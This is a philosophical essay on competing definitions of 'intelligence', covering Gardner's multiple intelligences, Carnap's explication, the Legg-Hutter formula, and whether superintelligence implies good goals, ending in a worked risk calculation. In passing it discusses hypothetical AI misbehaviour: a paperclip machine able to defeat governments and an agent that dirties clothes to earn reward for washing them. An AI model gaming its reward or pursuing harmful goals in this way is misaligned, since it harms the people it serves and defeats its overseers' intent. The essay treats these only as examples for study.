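In *On the three faces of intelligence*, Gardner (2002), a Harvard psychologist, recalls sitting on a conference panel with a senator, a congressman and a policy expert, unable to think why he was there. Halfway through, one panelist mentioned "intelligence" and another began to talk about the failures of the CIA. The organisers had matched speakers by keywords in their biographies, and all four had described themselves as experts on "intelligence", though Gardner meant something else by the word.

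Calling a system "intelligent" may bring it attention, funding or scrutiny from people who have never asked what the speaker meant by the word. Anyone who wants those effects needs this particular word, because even a perfect synonym would not have them.

In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept to explain why some disputes never end. His examples included "art" and "democracy". Hansen lists Gallie's seven criteria for such a concept. It must express approval of an achievement, and that achievement must be internally complex, open to change and describable in different ways. People on each side must know that others reject their use of the word, and must use it "both aggressively and defensively". They must all trace the concept back to a shared original example, and their competition must help sustain or develop what that example achieved.

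Hansen illustrates aggressive and defensive use with the term "assault rifle". An American firearms trade association says that only fully automatic guns are assault rifles, but under California law a semi-automatic rifle can count if it has a detachable magazine and a pistol grip. The association knows about the rival usage and tells its readers to correct anyone who follows it. It can hardly expect to persuade people who want to ban these guns, but Hansen points out that it can also address undecided people. A and B might likewise keep arguing without hope of convincing each other if others are listening.

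*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies Gallie's idea to AI. Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" and "general intelligence" meet several of Gallie's criteria, because they express approval, are complex and open to revision, and have rival users who know they are rivals. Aguilera Briones therefore expects that better evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the argument over AGI. Whoever sets the definition also determines when people can say that AGI has arrived, which could affect company valuations and regulation.

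Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the parties share an original example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, and Müller and Cannon appeal to it when they argue that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals. But A can measure a machine's success without comparing the machine to anybody. If A and B share no example, by Gallie's standard they may be arguing about two concepts rather than competing to develop one.

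Gallie's first criterion is also open to doubt. The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen argued that whether a concept is essentially contestable has nothing to do with whether it is evaluative, and Hansen finds the argument persuasive. If Väyrynen is right, people's continuing arguments about "intelligence" are not evidence that the word expresses approval.

The three accounts explain different things. Stevenson explains what one speaker does by redefining a word that already arouses strong feelings. Lexical effects belong to the word itself and can occur even when nobody is redefining anything or disagreeing. Gallie describes a whole dispute, in which people disagree about what deserves the praise the word gives. On Stevenson's account, A and B could stop arguing if their attitudes came to match. Gallie would expect the argument to continue, and thought it might do some good. If A and B care only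 about lexical effects, either might settle for any other word with the same effects.

### Is "intelligence" a thick term?

A thick term both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "brave" do. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that "intelligence" is a thick term, because when we judge how intelligent somebody is, we describe their behaviour and also judge how desirable it is. They cite earlier work on "health" and "well-being", which found that defining or measuring such things requires choices that depend on ethical values. They conclude that the same is true of AGI, since people who define it have to decide what counts as good behaviour in a machine.

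Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite tests for AI that value very different abilities. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose that an AI should have to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. The first test measures the ability to make money, while the second requires physical skills that many definitions of intelligence exclude. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that excluding such skills is a judgement about which tasks are valuable.

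These examples show that people rely on values when they decide what to measure, but it doesn't follow that the resulting term expresses approval, as the argument requires. Seismologists measure earthquakes partly because we care about collapsed buildings, but saying that an earthquake had a magnitude of seven does not praise it. Ordinary conversation provides better evidence that "intelligence" is thick, because it is nearly always a compliment to call someone intelligent and an insult to call them unintelligent.

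Even if "intelligence" is a thick term, B still has to show that people who use it are evaluating an agent's goals. Many people would call a bank robber who walks past armed guards brave. They admire how the robber faces danger, and may still think the robbery was wrong. Similarly, A could agree that "intelligent" expresses admiration, but say that the admiration is for the machine's skill at planning, however stupid the plan's purpose.

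In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave uses history to argue that the concept of intelligence is value-laden. He says people in power have long used claims about intelligence to justify their position, including the rule of men over women and of colonisers over the colonised. He thinks this history still affects how people talk about AI. For example, people who associate intelligence with the right to rule may easily imagine that a superintelligent machine would want to dominate us.

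This helps explain why the word has so much prestige and why people resent being called unintelligent. It does not show that fears of superintelligence are mistaken, because someone can use a machine's abilities and goals to argue that it would be dangerous, without mentioning intelligence.

A technical definition can probably remove the evaluative meaning of "intelligence" within a single piece of writing. When Russell credits *E. coli* with a little intelligence, no careful reader thinks he is complimenting the bacterium. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that such neutrality lasts. They discuss *Levels of AGI*, a framework by researchers at Google DeepMind intended to provide a "common language" for comparing AI models. *Levels of AGI* rejects definitions based only on economic value because people value other things too. That view is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what matters,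 so the framework is not as neutral as it appears.

This again shows that values affected the choice of tasks, not that the framework's labels are compliments. A harder problem for technical definitions is that writers who define a word in a paper can't control how people react to it elsewhere. Psychologists have dealt with this problem for about a century.

### Intelligence is what the tests test

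Early in the twentieth century, officials in Paris asked the psychologist Alfred Binet to help predict which children would struggle at school. As Gardner recounts in his 1999 essay *Who Owns Intelligence?*, Binet tried many questions and found the ones that best separated children who did well from those who did not. These questions became the first intelligence test. Americans soon adopted such tests, and during the First World War the US Army gave them to over a million recruits. Schools used them to pick out "gifted" and "feeble-minded" children.

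Intelligence tests were useful before there was agreement on what they measured. In 1923 the Harvard psychologist E. G. Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". Taken as a definition, this is about as technical as one could be, and it leaves out wisdom, good judgement and human worth. If Anna is more intelligent than Ben in this sense, that means only that she would score higher on the tests.

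Gardner calls the remark irritating and typical of a time when psychologists saw little need to ask what the scores meant as long as the tests gave some indication of success at school. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see a deeper problem, which is that comparing a test with other intelligence tests is a circular way to show that it measures intelligence. Researchers also arrived at this concept only by setting aside most of what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence" and keeping the part they could test.

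If Boring's definition had removed the word's evaluative meaning, parents would have had no more reason to be proud of a high IQ than of a high score in any other puzzle. But the scores kept the word's prestige and helped to decide how schools treated children. Gardner's *In a Nutshell* describes programmes for gifted children that admit a child with an IQ above 130 and turn away one with 129. In early published debates with the psychologist Lewis Terman, the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that the test questions were superficial and might be culturally biased, and that a short test could not determine anybody's intellectual potential. That last criticism would make little sense if everyone had understood "intelligence" to mean only the ability to do well in the test.

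The tests were also influential because they predicted success at school, which officials would have found useful under any name. Gardner says that the SAT, which many American colleges use to choose students, is a thinly disguised intelligence test. Its title does not include "intelligence", and it remained just as important after its owners changed what the letters stand for. Once institutions rely on a test to make decisions, it can probably keep its influence without the word. People who have no such test need the word's prestige more.

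### "Seven Talents"

Gardner was in that position when he challenged the psychologists who design intelligence tests. In 1979 a Dutch foundation gave Harvard researchers a large grant to study human potential, and Gardner's part was to write a book on what scientists had learned about human cognition. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he argued that people have at least seven fairly independent intelligences rather than a single general one. The seven he listed were linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic (skill in using the body), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other things in nature.

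In *Multiple Intelligences*, Gardner (2011) recalls that at some point he decided to call the seven faculties in his theory "intelligences" rather than "assorted abilities" or "sundry gifts". He says this "seemingly minor lexical substitution" proved very important, and he is "quite confident" that a book called "Seven Talents" would have received less attention. According to the Harvard Gazette's *multiple interests* (2010), he told an audience that he would not have been standing in front of them if he had called the seven "abilities" or "powers".

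Gardner's colleague David Feldman believes that Gardner chose the word to "slay IQ". Gardner denies this, and says he finds no sign in his papers or memory that he had much interest in such a fight. He may still have given a persuasive definition, because Stevenson allowed that the purpose could be unconscious. No one can be sure how the book would have done with another title. But Gardner has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the word helped, since that would make his theory look less responsible for his success.

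He also had an argument for his usage. In *In a Nutshell*, he asks us to think of a brilliant chess player, a world-class violinist and a champion athlete. If they are intelligent in what they do, why do intelligence tests fail to identify them? If they are not, what makes them capable of such feats? One could answer the second question with "talent". Gardner describes his intelligences as "a set of abilities, talents, or mental skills", so he did not deny that they were talents too.

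The psychologist Daniel Willingham's main complaint about the name "multiple intelligences" is that Howard Gardner took what others had called talents or abilities and "renamed them intelligences". In *Reframing the Mind*, Willingham points out that earlier researchers, including Cyril Burt and Louis Thurstone, had already discussed musical, athletic and other abilities. He suspects that teachers would have had little interest in a theory of different talents, because they already knew that some children are good at music and others at sport.

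Gardner replies that it does not matter whether we call these abilities talents or intelligences, provided we use the same word for all of them. He sees no good reason to honour skill with language and logic by giving it a special name. People could treat the abilities equally either by calling music an intelligence or by calling mathematics a talent. Gardner's book called them all intelligences, and he says it would have attracted much less interest if it had called them talents.

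In a comment on Crooked Timber's *Multiple Intelligences* (2008), the economist John Quiggin objected to this kind of promotion. He suggested that people who call every ability "intelligence" arguably accept the assumption that intelligence is all that matters. Somebody who thinks music is as valuable as mathematics could say so without first arguing that musicians are intelligent. Similarly, if B is worried that people admire intelligence too much, B could try to persuade them to admire it less.

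Willingham argues that the name also misled teachers. People had long associated "intelligence" with the skills children need at school, so when Gardner announced new intelligences, many readers concluded that schools should teach all of them. Others thought one intelligence could substitute for another, so that a musical child could learn mathematics through music. Willingham describes a book that suggests spelling words with twigs and leaves, and lessons in which children form punctuation marks with their bodies or give each mark an animal sound. But Gardner said that the theory does not determine what schools should teach, and that a child weak in mathematics cannot simply use musical intelligence instead.

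We would expect this if a word keeps its role when its definition changes. Gardner changed what "intelligence" covered, and some teachers went on treating whatever it covered as something to teach. But Willingham admits that there is little hard evidence about what teachers did in their classrooms, and some may have liked these activities for other reasons.

Gardner and Willingham would still disagree about whether the abilities are independent if they both stopped saying "intelligence", so their dispute was only partly verbal by Chalmers's definition. Willingham says that a century of data shows the abilities are not independent. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do somewhat better on the others, though scores on two mathematics tests are more closely related to each other than to scores on a vocabulary test. A review of 60 years of results from about 130,000 people supported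 this pattern, which suggests a general factor with more specific abilities below it.

Gardner says that teachers took more interest in his theory of multiple intelligences than psychologists did. Most psychologists continued to believe in some form of general intelligence, but he changed the way many people outside psychology used the word "intelligence". In 2004, a conference in China on multiple intelligences attracted 2,500 papers.

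### Where Gardner drew the line

Gardner recognised that he was in a struggle over a word. In *Who Owns Intelligence?*, he writes that experts are competing for the "ownership" of intelligence, which had long belonged to the people who design intelligence tests. By then, Daniel Goleman had made "emotional intelligence" famous, and the psychiatrist Robert Coles had written about the "moral intelligence" of children, by which he meant a strong sense of right and wrong and the willingness to act on it. Coles's concept is close to what B wants "intelligence" to mean.

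Gardner compares the definition of intelligence to an elastic band, which can stretch to include music and the understanding of other people but will snap if it also has to include character, motivation or creativity. On his website, Multiple Intelligences Oasis, he writes that any intelligence is "value-neutral" and can serve good or bad ends. The poet Goethe and the Nazi propagandist Goebbels were both masters of German, so both had a great deal of linguistic intelligence. Gardner thinks we should judge people by how they use their intelligences, not by which ones they have.

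He is equally neutral about goals when he discusses what it means to act intelligently. In his 2002 essay, he says we cannot call a performance by the pianist Alfred Brendel intelligent without some idea of what Brendel was trying to achieve. But he could dislike the performance and still agree it was intelligent, if someone convinced him that it made sense in Brendel's terms. By that standard, a well-designed paperclip factory would be intelligent, whatever we think of the goal of filling the world with paperclips.

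Gardner wanted musicians and athletes to share in the prestige of the word "intelligence", but he did not want to extend it to people for being morally good. He thought that stretching the definition that far would make earlier research on intelligence useless. B could reply that psychologists could continue that research under another name. But B would then be offering them a substitute word, which is what B refused to accept from A.

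## Which concept should the word express?

People's reasons for wanting the word "intelligence" to express their own concept do not show which concept it should express. But a dispute about a word can have a right answer, as when people disagree about whether to call a tomato a fruit in a biology class. We need standards for comparing concepts to decide whether A's or B's is better.

### What makes one concept better than another

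Carnap, who separated the two concepts of probability, also proposed a general method for improving concepts, which he called explication. He described it as "the transformation of an inexact, prescientific concept" into an exact one (quoted in De Benedetto 2023), though he later made clear that exactness is relative. Chen explains that Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, because the old concept is too vague to settle the matter. In his view, we can ask only whether the new concept is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another.

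Carnap gave four criteria for a new concept that replaces an old one. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most cases; exact, with clear rules for its use; fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws or theorems; and simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, similarity keeps the new concept relevant, while the other criteria make switching worthwhile. Simplicity matters only when several concepts do well on the other three.

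Chen shows why similarity matters with a deliberately silly definition. If we defined intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, the concept would be exact and simple, but nobody means that by the word. Some loss of similarity can be worthwhile, though. Carnap's example was "fish", which people once applied to most animals that live in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes mammals, because it was more useful for stating what they had discovered.

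The zoologists' concept also follows a division that existed before there was a word for it. We can ask whether minds divide in a similar way. If capable agents nearly always came to have reasonable goals, B's concept would pick out a real group, and it would be natural for one word to cover both capability and good goals. If capability and goals vary independently, B's concept would be more like a word for things that are both heavy and green. So the prediction on which Häggström disagrees with Müller and Cannon has some bearing on what the word should mean. The orthogonality thesis alone does not settle this, because it concerns which agents are possible, and a useful classification depends more on which agents are likely to exist.

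There may be no natural boundary where we need a distinction. The philosopher Sally Haslanger faced this problem when she wrote about gender and race. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare lists three questions she distinguishes: what our concept of something is, what natural kind (if any) our word tracks, and what concept would best serve our purposes. Haslanger favours the third question, because "the world by itself can't tell us what gender is". She defined "woman" partly in terms of social subordination. She knew that few people mean this by the word, but she wanted a concept that would help people recognise injustice and fight it.

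Haslanger asks which *legitimate* purposes a concept would serve. This qualification matters for "intelligence" because a concept can also serve a bad purpose well. If Cave's history is right, colonisers found it very useful to have a concept of intelligence by which they counted as more intelligent than the people they colonised.

The standards can conflict, so we have to know what A and B want the concept for. A mainly wants to predict what machines will be able to do, while B mainly wants to say which minds deserve admiration and trust. Both purposes seem legitimate, and a concept might serve one much better than the other.

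### Whether a new definition changes the subject

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication could not solve philosophical problems about everyday concepts. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart. He argued that anyone who answers a question about an ordinary concept by introducing a scientific one has changed the subject. *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (2020) argues that "changing the subject" is an unfair summary of his more detailed critique, but even this simple version raises a problem for A.

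Someone might ask whether machines will ever be intelligent because they wonder whether a machine could understand what matters in life. If A replies that machines will soon achieve goals in a very wide range of environments, that may be true and important, but, like the physiology textbook, it doesn't answer their question.

Carnap replied to Strawson that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred jobs but worse than a specialised tool at some of them. A more recent reply is that a new concept doesn't change the subject if it does the same job as the old one. Someone who asks whether a machine is intelligent may want to know whether it could outwit us. A's definition is more useful for answering that question than the everyday concept, because it makes clearer what would count as outwitting us.

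Whether A or B has changed the subject therefore depends on what the person wanted to know. People talk about evil geniuses and criminal masterminds without sensing a contradiction. If a bank manager asks whether a gang is intelligent enough to get into the vault, B changes the subject by answering that robbing banks is wrong.

### The case for the goal-neutral sense

A's concept can be much more exact than its rivals. Chen quotes a dictionary that defines intelligence as the ability "to understand and learn well" and to form reasoned judgements. The trouble is that scientists have not agreed on what understanding is, and learning well may mean one thing for a person and another for a machine. Legg and Hutter avoid both expressions. They turn their definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

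Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing actions based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, can be any game, puzzle or situation that a computer could in principle simulate. After each action, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which always lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight, 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, and adds up the results over the whole set of environments, E. The total, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

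Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter also want to favour agents that look for simple explanations. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gives 58 next. We think someone who answers 10 is more intelligent than someone who answers 58, although both answers fit the evidence.

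Adding up results from many environments also reduces the effect of luck. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks you "Yes or No?" about each. You get the note whenever you say yes, so you soon learn to say yes every time. You don't know that he will shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth. A person too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive, but we would not call that person more intelligent.

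To see how the sum works, imagine that there are only two environments. One is a game with two buttons that pays the agent whenever it presses a different button from last time. The other is chess. Let the button game have a complexity of 2 bits and chess a complexity of 5, so that their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. (The real programs would be far longer.) A general learner expects a reward of 0.8 in the button game and 0.2 in chess. A chess program expects 0.1 in the button game and 1 in chess. Their totals are:

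Learner: (1/4 × 0.8) + (1/32 × 0.2) = 0.206

Chess program: (1/4 × 0.1) + (1/32 × 1) = 0.056

The learner scores almost four times as high, although it is hopeless at chess.

The formula makes no reference to human beings, which helps when comparing them with animals or machines. An IQ score only shows how somebody did relative to other people, so it means little for a machine unlike any of them. Legg and Hutter want a measure that could apply to a fly, a dog or a program. They use rewards because many of these subjects can't be told what to do, just as animal psychologists use food because they can't explain a task to a rat.

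The formula also doesn't measure whether a goal is good. One environment may reward an agent for curing a disease and another for spreading it, and learning to do either will raise the agent's score. This lets A clearly describe an agent that is extremely capable and would do terrible things.

The formula is exact, but no program can calculate K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness developed a way to estimate an agent's score and acknowledged that the original is "only a theoretical definition" that nobody can apply directly to real agents.

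A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter thought this would matter little, because switching from one reference computer to another changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits. But a few bits can change the result a lot. Suppose that on another computer chess took 2 bits and the button game took 5. The weights would swap, so the learner's total would fall to 0.075 and the chess program's would rise to 0.253.

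Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved something much stronger. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference computer on which it gets very close to the highest possible score. They also proved that AIXI, an ideal agent that gets the top score on its own reference computer, can score close to zero on another. Leike and Hutter call the computers in these proofs unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to say which computer is the natural one.

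B can fairly reply that A's concept is exact only after someone decides which environments should count most, and that this decision is a judgement about what matters. A has to accept this, but can add that people may agree on a set of tasks without agreeing about which final goals are good. They can then publish the tasks and let others check the scores.

### Capable agents that do not want the reward

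The phrase "ability to achieve goals" suggests judging an agent by its own goals, but in the formula the environment supplies the reward and the agent does well only by collecting it. Legg and Hutter say that the agent's goal is fixed in one sense, because it always has to maximise reward. They don't find this very limiting, because an environment can reward almost anything, just as a trainer can give a dog treats for many different tricks.

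Measuring intelligence by the reward a machine earns across many environments can underrate a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. In an environment that rewards winning at chess, where nothing it does will produce a paperclip, the machine could beat any human champion but has no reason to try. If the same is true in most environments, it will get a poor score even if it could defeat every government on Earth.

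An agent that actively avoids reward does even worse, and a perfect reward minimiser gets the lowest score of all. Yet Leike and Hutter point out that getting a very low score is just as hard as getting a very high one, because reversing the rewards would turn a perfect minimiser into a perfect maximiser.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the formula to include punishments, so that rewards run from −1 to 1. Every environment then has a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped. The paper shows how to choose a reference computer that gives both versions the same weight. On such a computer, an agent that ignores rewards scores zero. For example, an agent that always presses the same button may gain something by luck in one environment, but it loses the same amount in the mirror image. An agent that pursues punishment as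 skilfully as another pursues reward gets the negative of the other's score.

Alexander and Hutter then consider dropping the minus sign. Someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test must know the answers as well as someone who gets every question right, so we might assume the mistakes were deliberate. They say that dropping the sign would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better. They don't choose between the version with the sign, which measures performance, and the version without it, which measures how consistently an agent can push its reward to either extreme.

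This would let the agent that seeks punishment count as intelligent, but not a paperclip machine that ignores rewards, because dropping the sign from a score of zero leaves it at zero. The machine would score higher only if it collected rewards to help it make paperclips. A therefore cannot use the formula as it stands to show that the machine is superintelligent.

One possible repair to the formula is to ask how well an agent *could* achieve a wide range of goals if it had them. This is better than scoring each agent by its own goals, which would give an almost perfect score everywhere to an agent that wanted only to sit still. It is also closer to what Bostrom means by instrumental reasoning, and the paperclip machine would score very highly. But it is harder to measure, because nobody can simply give the machine another goal and watch what happens. So the formula is a flawed version of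 the goal-neutral concept, but its flaws are not a reason to prefer B's concept.

### The case for the goal-laden sense

A's concept is weakest on similarity to the everyday concept. Chen imagines an AI that is rewarded for washing dirty clothes and so starts dirtying clean ones. Chen compares this with the paperclip machine and says that an agent that disregards everything except its reward clearly does not fit our ordinary idea of intelligence. We usually expect an intelligent person to have some understanding and good judgement, and we would be surprised if they washed the same shirt forever.

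Chen also thinks that definitions like Legg and Hutter's, based on coping with many environments, cover too much. Few people would call viruses or tardigrades intelligent, yet some viruses can infect several species, and tardigrades, which are tiny animals, survive freezing temperatures and extreme pressure.

A can reply that Carnap expected some departure from ordinary usage. He wrote that "considerable differences are permitted", and the zoologists' concept of fish left out whales. Ordinary usage does not wholly support B either, since people readily speak of evil geniuses. It connects intelligence with understanding and good judgement, but a criminal mastermind can have plenty of both when choosing means. There is much weaker evidence that ordinary usage connects intelligence with good final goals.

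B also has an argument that does not depend on how people talk. A mind can reflect on its goals well or badly, so this looks like a cognitive skill, and it seems arbitrary to leave it out of intelligence. Geudens (2026) makes this case in an opinionated newsletter, *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*. He argues that a generally intelligent system must be able to correct its picture of the world, and also to re-examine the goals it has been given, an ability he calls "normative generality". A system that can revise every step of a plan but never ask whether the plan was worth making cannot think about something important, so its intelligence is not fully general.

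Geudens says that such a system should recognise when a goal is incoherent, destructive, based on false premises or simply unworthy. Recognising these flaws takes different abilities. Suppose a machine's goal is to serve a king who, unknown to it, died years ago. It can discover the mistake through good information and sound reasoning, without any view about what is valuable. A can count that as intelligence, because the same skills would help with almost any goal. To see that a goal is *unworthy*, the machine also needs a standard of worth. As Häggström argued, a paperclip machine would apply the standard it already has.

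Geudens suggests testing whether a system can tell its creators that their goals are foolish. The paperclip machine would probably pass, since it can write a competent essay on whether paperclips are worth making. To fail the machine, examiners would have to judge whether it then adopted better goals. Geudens has little confidence in governments and companies to judge that, and does not say who should.

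B can answer that an inexact concept can still be useful, since we often assess people's moral reasoning without an agreed theory of morality, for example when we choose a judge or a guardian for a child. This is a reasonable defence of B's concept in everyday life. It helps less when we compare a person with a machine, because people who agree about how to recognise a good guardian may have no idea what reasonable goals for a machine would be.

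The psychologist Robert Sternberg has been on both sides of this argument. His early definition of intelligence was goal-neutral, since it meant skill at achieving whatever you want in life. Chen reports that by 2019 Sternberg saw all intelligent behaviour as contributing in some way to biological adaptation. In a 2021 book, Sternberg proposed that schools teach and test "adaptive intelligence", meaning the use of our talents for the common good. He complained that the usual idea of intelligence had helped produce new technology but also pollution, climate change and more destructive weapons.

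Adaptation, measured by survival, would not give B the right answers, though it seems a less vague standard than "good goals" because we can at least observe whether a species survives. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. A paperclip machine that wiped out humanity and spread through the galaxy would also have adapted very well. Sternberg's concept excludes it only because he requires intelligence to serve the common good, a moral standard that people will dispute like any other. He also adds the word "adaptive", so someone could accept his proposal for schools and still use the plain word "intelligence" as A does.

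B still has to explain how we should describe a very capable agent with terrible goals. B can say that other words, such as "capable" and "powerful", still let us state the facts about such an agent and warn people about it. This is true, but A can say the same about B's concept, since English already has "wise" for somebody who reflects well on what to pursue and "good" for somebody who pursues it.

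The goal-neutral sense is better than the stronger version of B's for describing what machines can do. It is more exact, it applies to very different agents, and it separates ability from the goodness of goals, since the two may well vary independently. B's weaker requirement, the ability to reflect on goals, is easier to accept. We can test for it to some extent, and A could include it without agreeing that intelligent agents have good goals. B's concept is more useful than A's for deciding whom to trust, though B would have to show that we can't use "wise" for that purpose instead.

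### Using several concepts, or giving up the word

A and B both assume that the word should express one concept. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that we will find a universal definition. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes intelligence as a property with many facets, including learning, reasoning, planning, understanding and using resources efficiently. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that language models are intelligent and understand what they say, while LeCun has said that AI systems are not as smart as a house cat. Nguyen attributes much of this kind of conflict to people judging different facets and calling them all "intelligence". He argues that having a separate term for each facet would make the debates more precise.

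Nguyen's list includes achieving goals but not whether the goals are good, so B would want to add another facet. B might also accept all of the new terms and then ask which of them newspapers should shorten to "intelligence".

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to the idea that we can rank minds from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, so they agree with A about goals. But there are very many possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weigh them. A system might score 3.56 for intelligence under one model and get a very different score under another that is equally plausible.

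Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the scheme in which AI progresses from "narrow" to "general" to "superintelligent", and talk instead about "familiar" and "strange" intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it is like ours, either in how it behaves or in how it works inside. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either. A strange intelligence may be brilliant at one task and make an absurd mistake at the next. For example, an image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that such mistakes do not prove a lack of general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that humans lack it. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has the other abilities we would expect in a person with that score.

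The worked sum supports their view, since the learner and the chess program swapped ranks when the weights changed. But an agent that scored 0.9 in the button game and 1 in chess would beat the learner whatever the weights. Likewise, if a machine were better than us at every task, we could call it more intelligent without first finding the correct scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is less likely than one with a mixture of superhuman abilities and odd weaknesses. "Superintelligent" would be a misleading word for a machine with that mixture, but a machine that is bad at recognising strawberries might still be able to outplan a government, so it could still be dangerous.

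Their argument also makes things harder for B. They observe that we have difficulty even understanding an octopus's goals, because its life is so different from ours. Deciding whether a much stranger mind's goals were reasonable would be harder still.

We might instead give up the word. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has drawn a comparison with phlogiston, the substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed escaped from things as they burned. After Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as a reaction with oxygen, chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist and stopped using the word rather than redefining it. If there is no single thing behind all the behaviour we call intelligent, perhaps we should stop using "intelligence" too.

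The comparison with phlogiston works best against people who think of intelligence as a hidden quantity that explains why an agent does well at many different tasks. Research might show that machines have no such quantity, even if humans do. The comparison works less well against A. Chemists introduced phlogiston to explain burning, but A uses "intelligence" to describe how well an agent achieves goals, and some agents clearly do this better than others. B's concept also describes a real difference, since some agents clearly have better goals than others. Even after a discovery like Lavoisier's, A and B would both have something to describe and could keep arguing about which concept the word "intelligence" should express.

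A 2026 position paper on metaphysical questions in AI recommends that we judge a definition of intelligence by what it helps us do, such as devise tests, find ways in which systems fail, predict their behaviour or design them. It rejects both the view that intelligence has a true essence to be discovered and the view that arguments about definitions are only word games. Different definitions may be useful for different research, so none of them has to be the correct one. Defining intelligence by learning speed, for example, directs attention to how quickly a system picks up a new task, while defining it by achievement of goals directs attention to what the system can already do.

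A's concept does well by these standards because it suggests tests and helps predict what a system could do. The requirement that an agent can reflect on its goals also does fairly well, because it draws attention to one way systems fail, which is by perfectly carrying out an instruction that rests on a mistake. The requirement that an agent's goals be good is less useful for prediction, though it might guide design by reminding engineers what they want.

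But these are mostly the concerns of people who study and build machines. Haslanger's approach would also consider the legitimate purposes of other people who use the word. Nadia and Tom, for instance, would have to ask what pupils need from the glossary. The chapter on the paperclip machine needs Nadia's definition, because it describes something very good at achieving a terrible goal. A chapter on when to follow a machine's advice would need Tom's concept, but Tom could introduce it there as "wisdom".

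## What a change of definition does to a risk assessment

A textbook can use different concepts of intelligence in different chapters, but a risk assessment often has to give a single number, such as the probability that a superintelligent machine would be harmful. Redefining "superintelligent" can change that number a great deal, even if the machines stay the same.

### A hundred systems

Suppose engineers are about to build one of 100 possible AI systems. The systems are equally competent, and each could plan better than any government. Seventy have final goals that would lead them to do terrible harm, and the other 30 have good ones. The engineers cannot tell which are which, so they are equally likely to build any of them. The government asks A and B how likely a superintelligence is to be harmful.

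A uses the goal-neutral sense, counts all 100 systems as superintelligent and answers 70%. B uses the stronger goal-laden sense, which requires good goals, so B counts only 30 systems, none of them harmful, and answers 0%. Both answers are correct, given what A and B mean by "superintelligent". Someone who requires only the ability to reflect on goals might give a third answer, which would be 65% if 80 of the systems have this ability and 52 of those are harmful.

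| | Goal-neutral sense | Must reflect on goals | Must have good goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent systems | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Harmful superintelligent systems | 70 | 52 | 0 |
| Share of superintelligent systems that are harmful | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Harmful systems that are not superintelligent | 0 | 18 | 70 |
| All harmful systems | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The engineers have a 70% chance of building a harmful system, whichever column the government reads. Let S mean that a system is superintelligent and H that it is harmful. The overall probability of harm is then:

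P(H) = P(H | S) × P(S) + P(H | not S) × P(not S)

P(H | S) is the probability that a system is harmful if it is superintelligent, which is what the government asked about. For A, every system is superintelligent, so the sum is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. For the person who requires reflection, it is (0.65 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.7, and for B it is (0 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.7) = 0.7. A new definition moves harmful systems from one term of the sum to the other without changing the total.

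A new definition cannot lower a risk, but it can lead people to overlook one if they look only at the first half of the sum. It could even raise the real risk if the government heard "0%" and told the engineers to stop checking what goals their system has.

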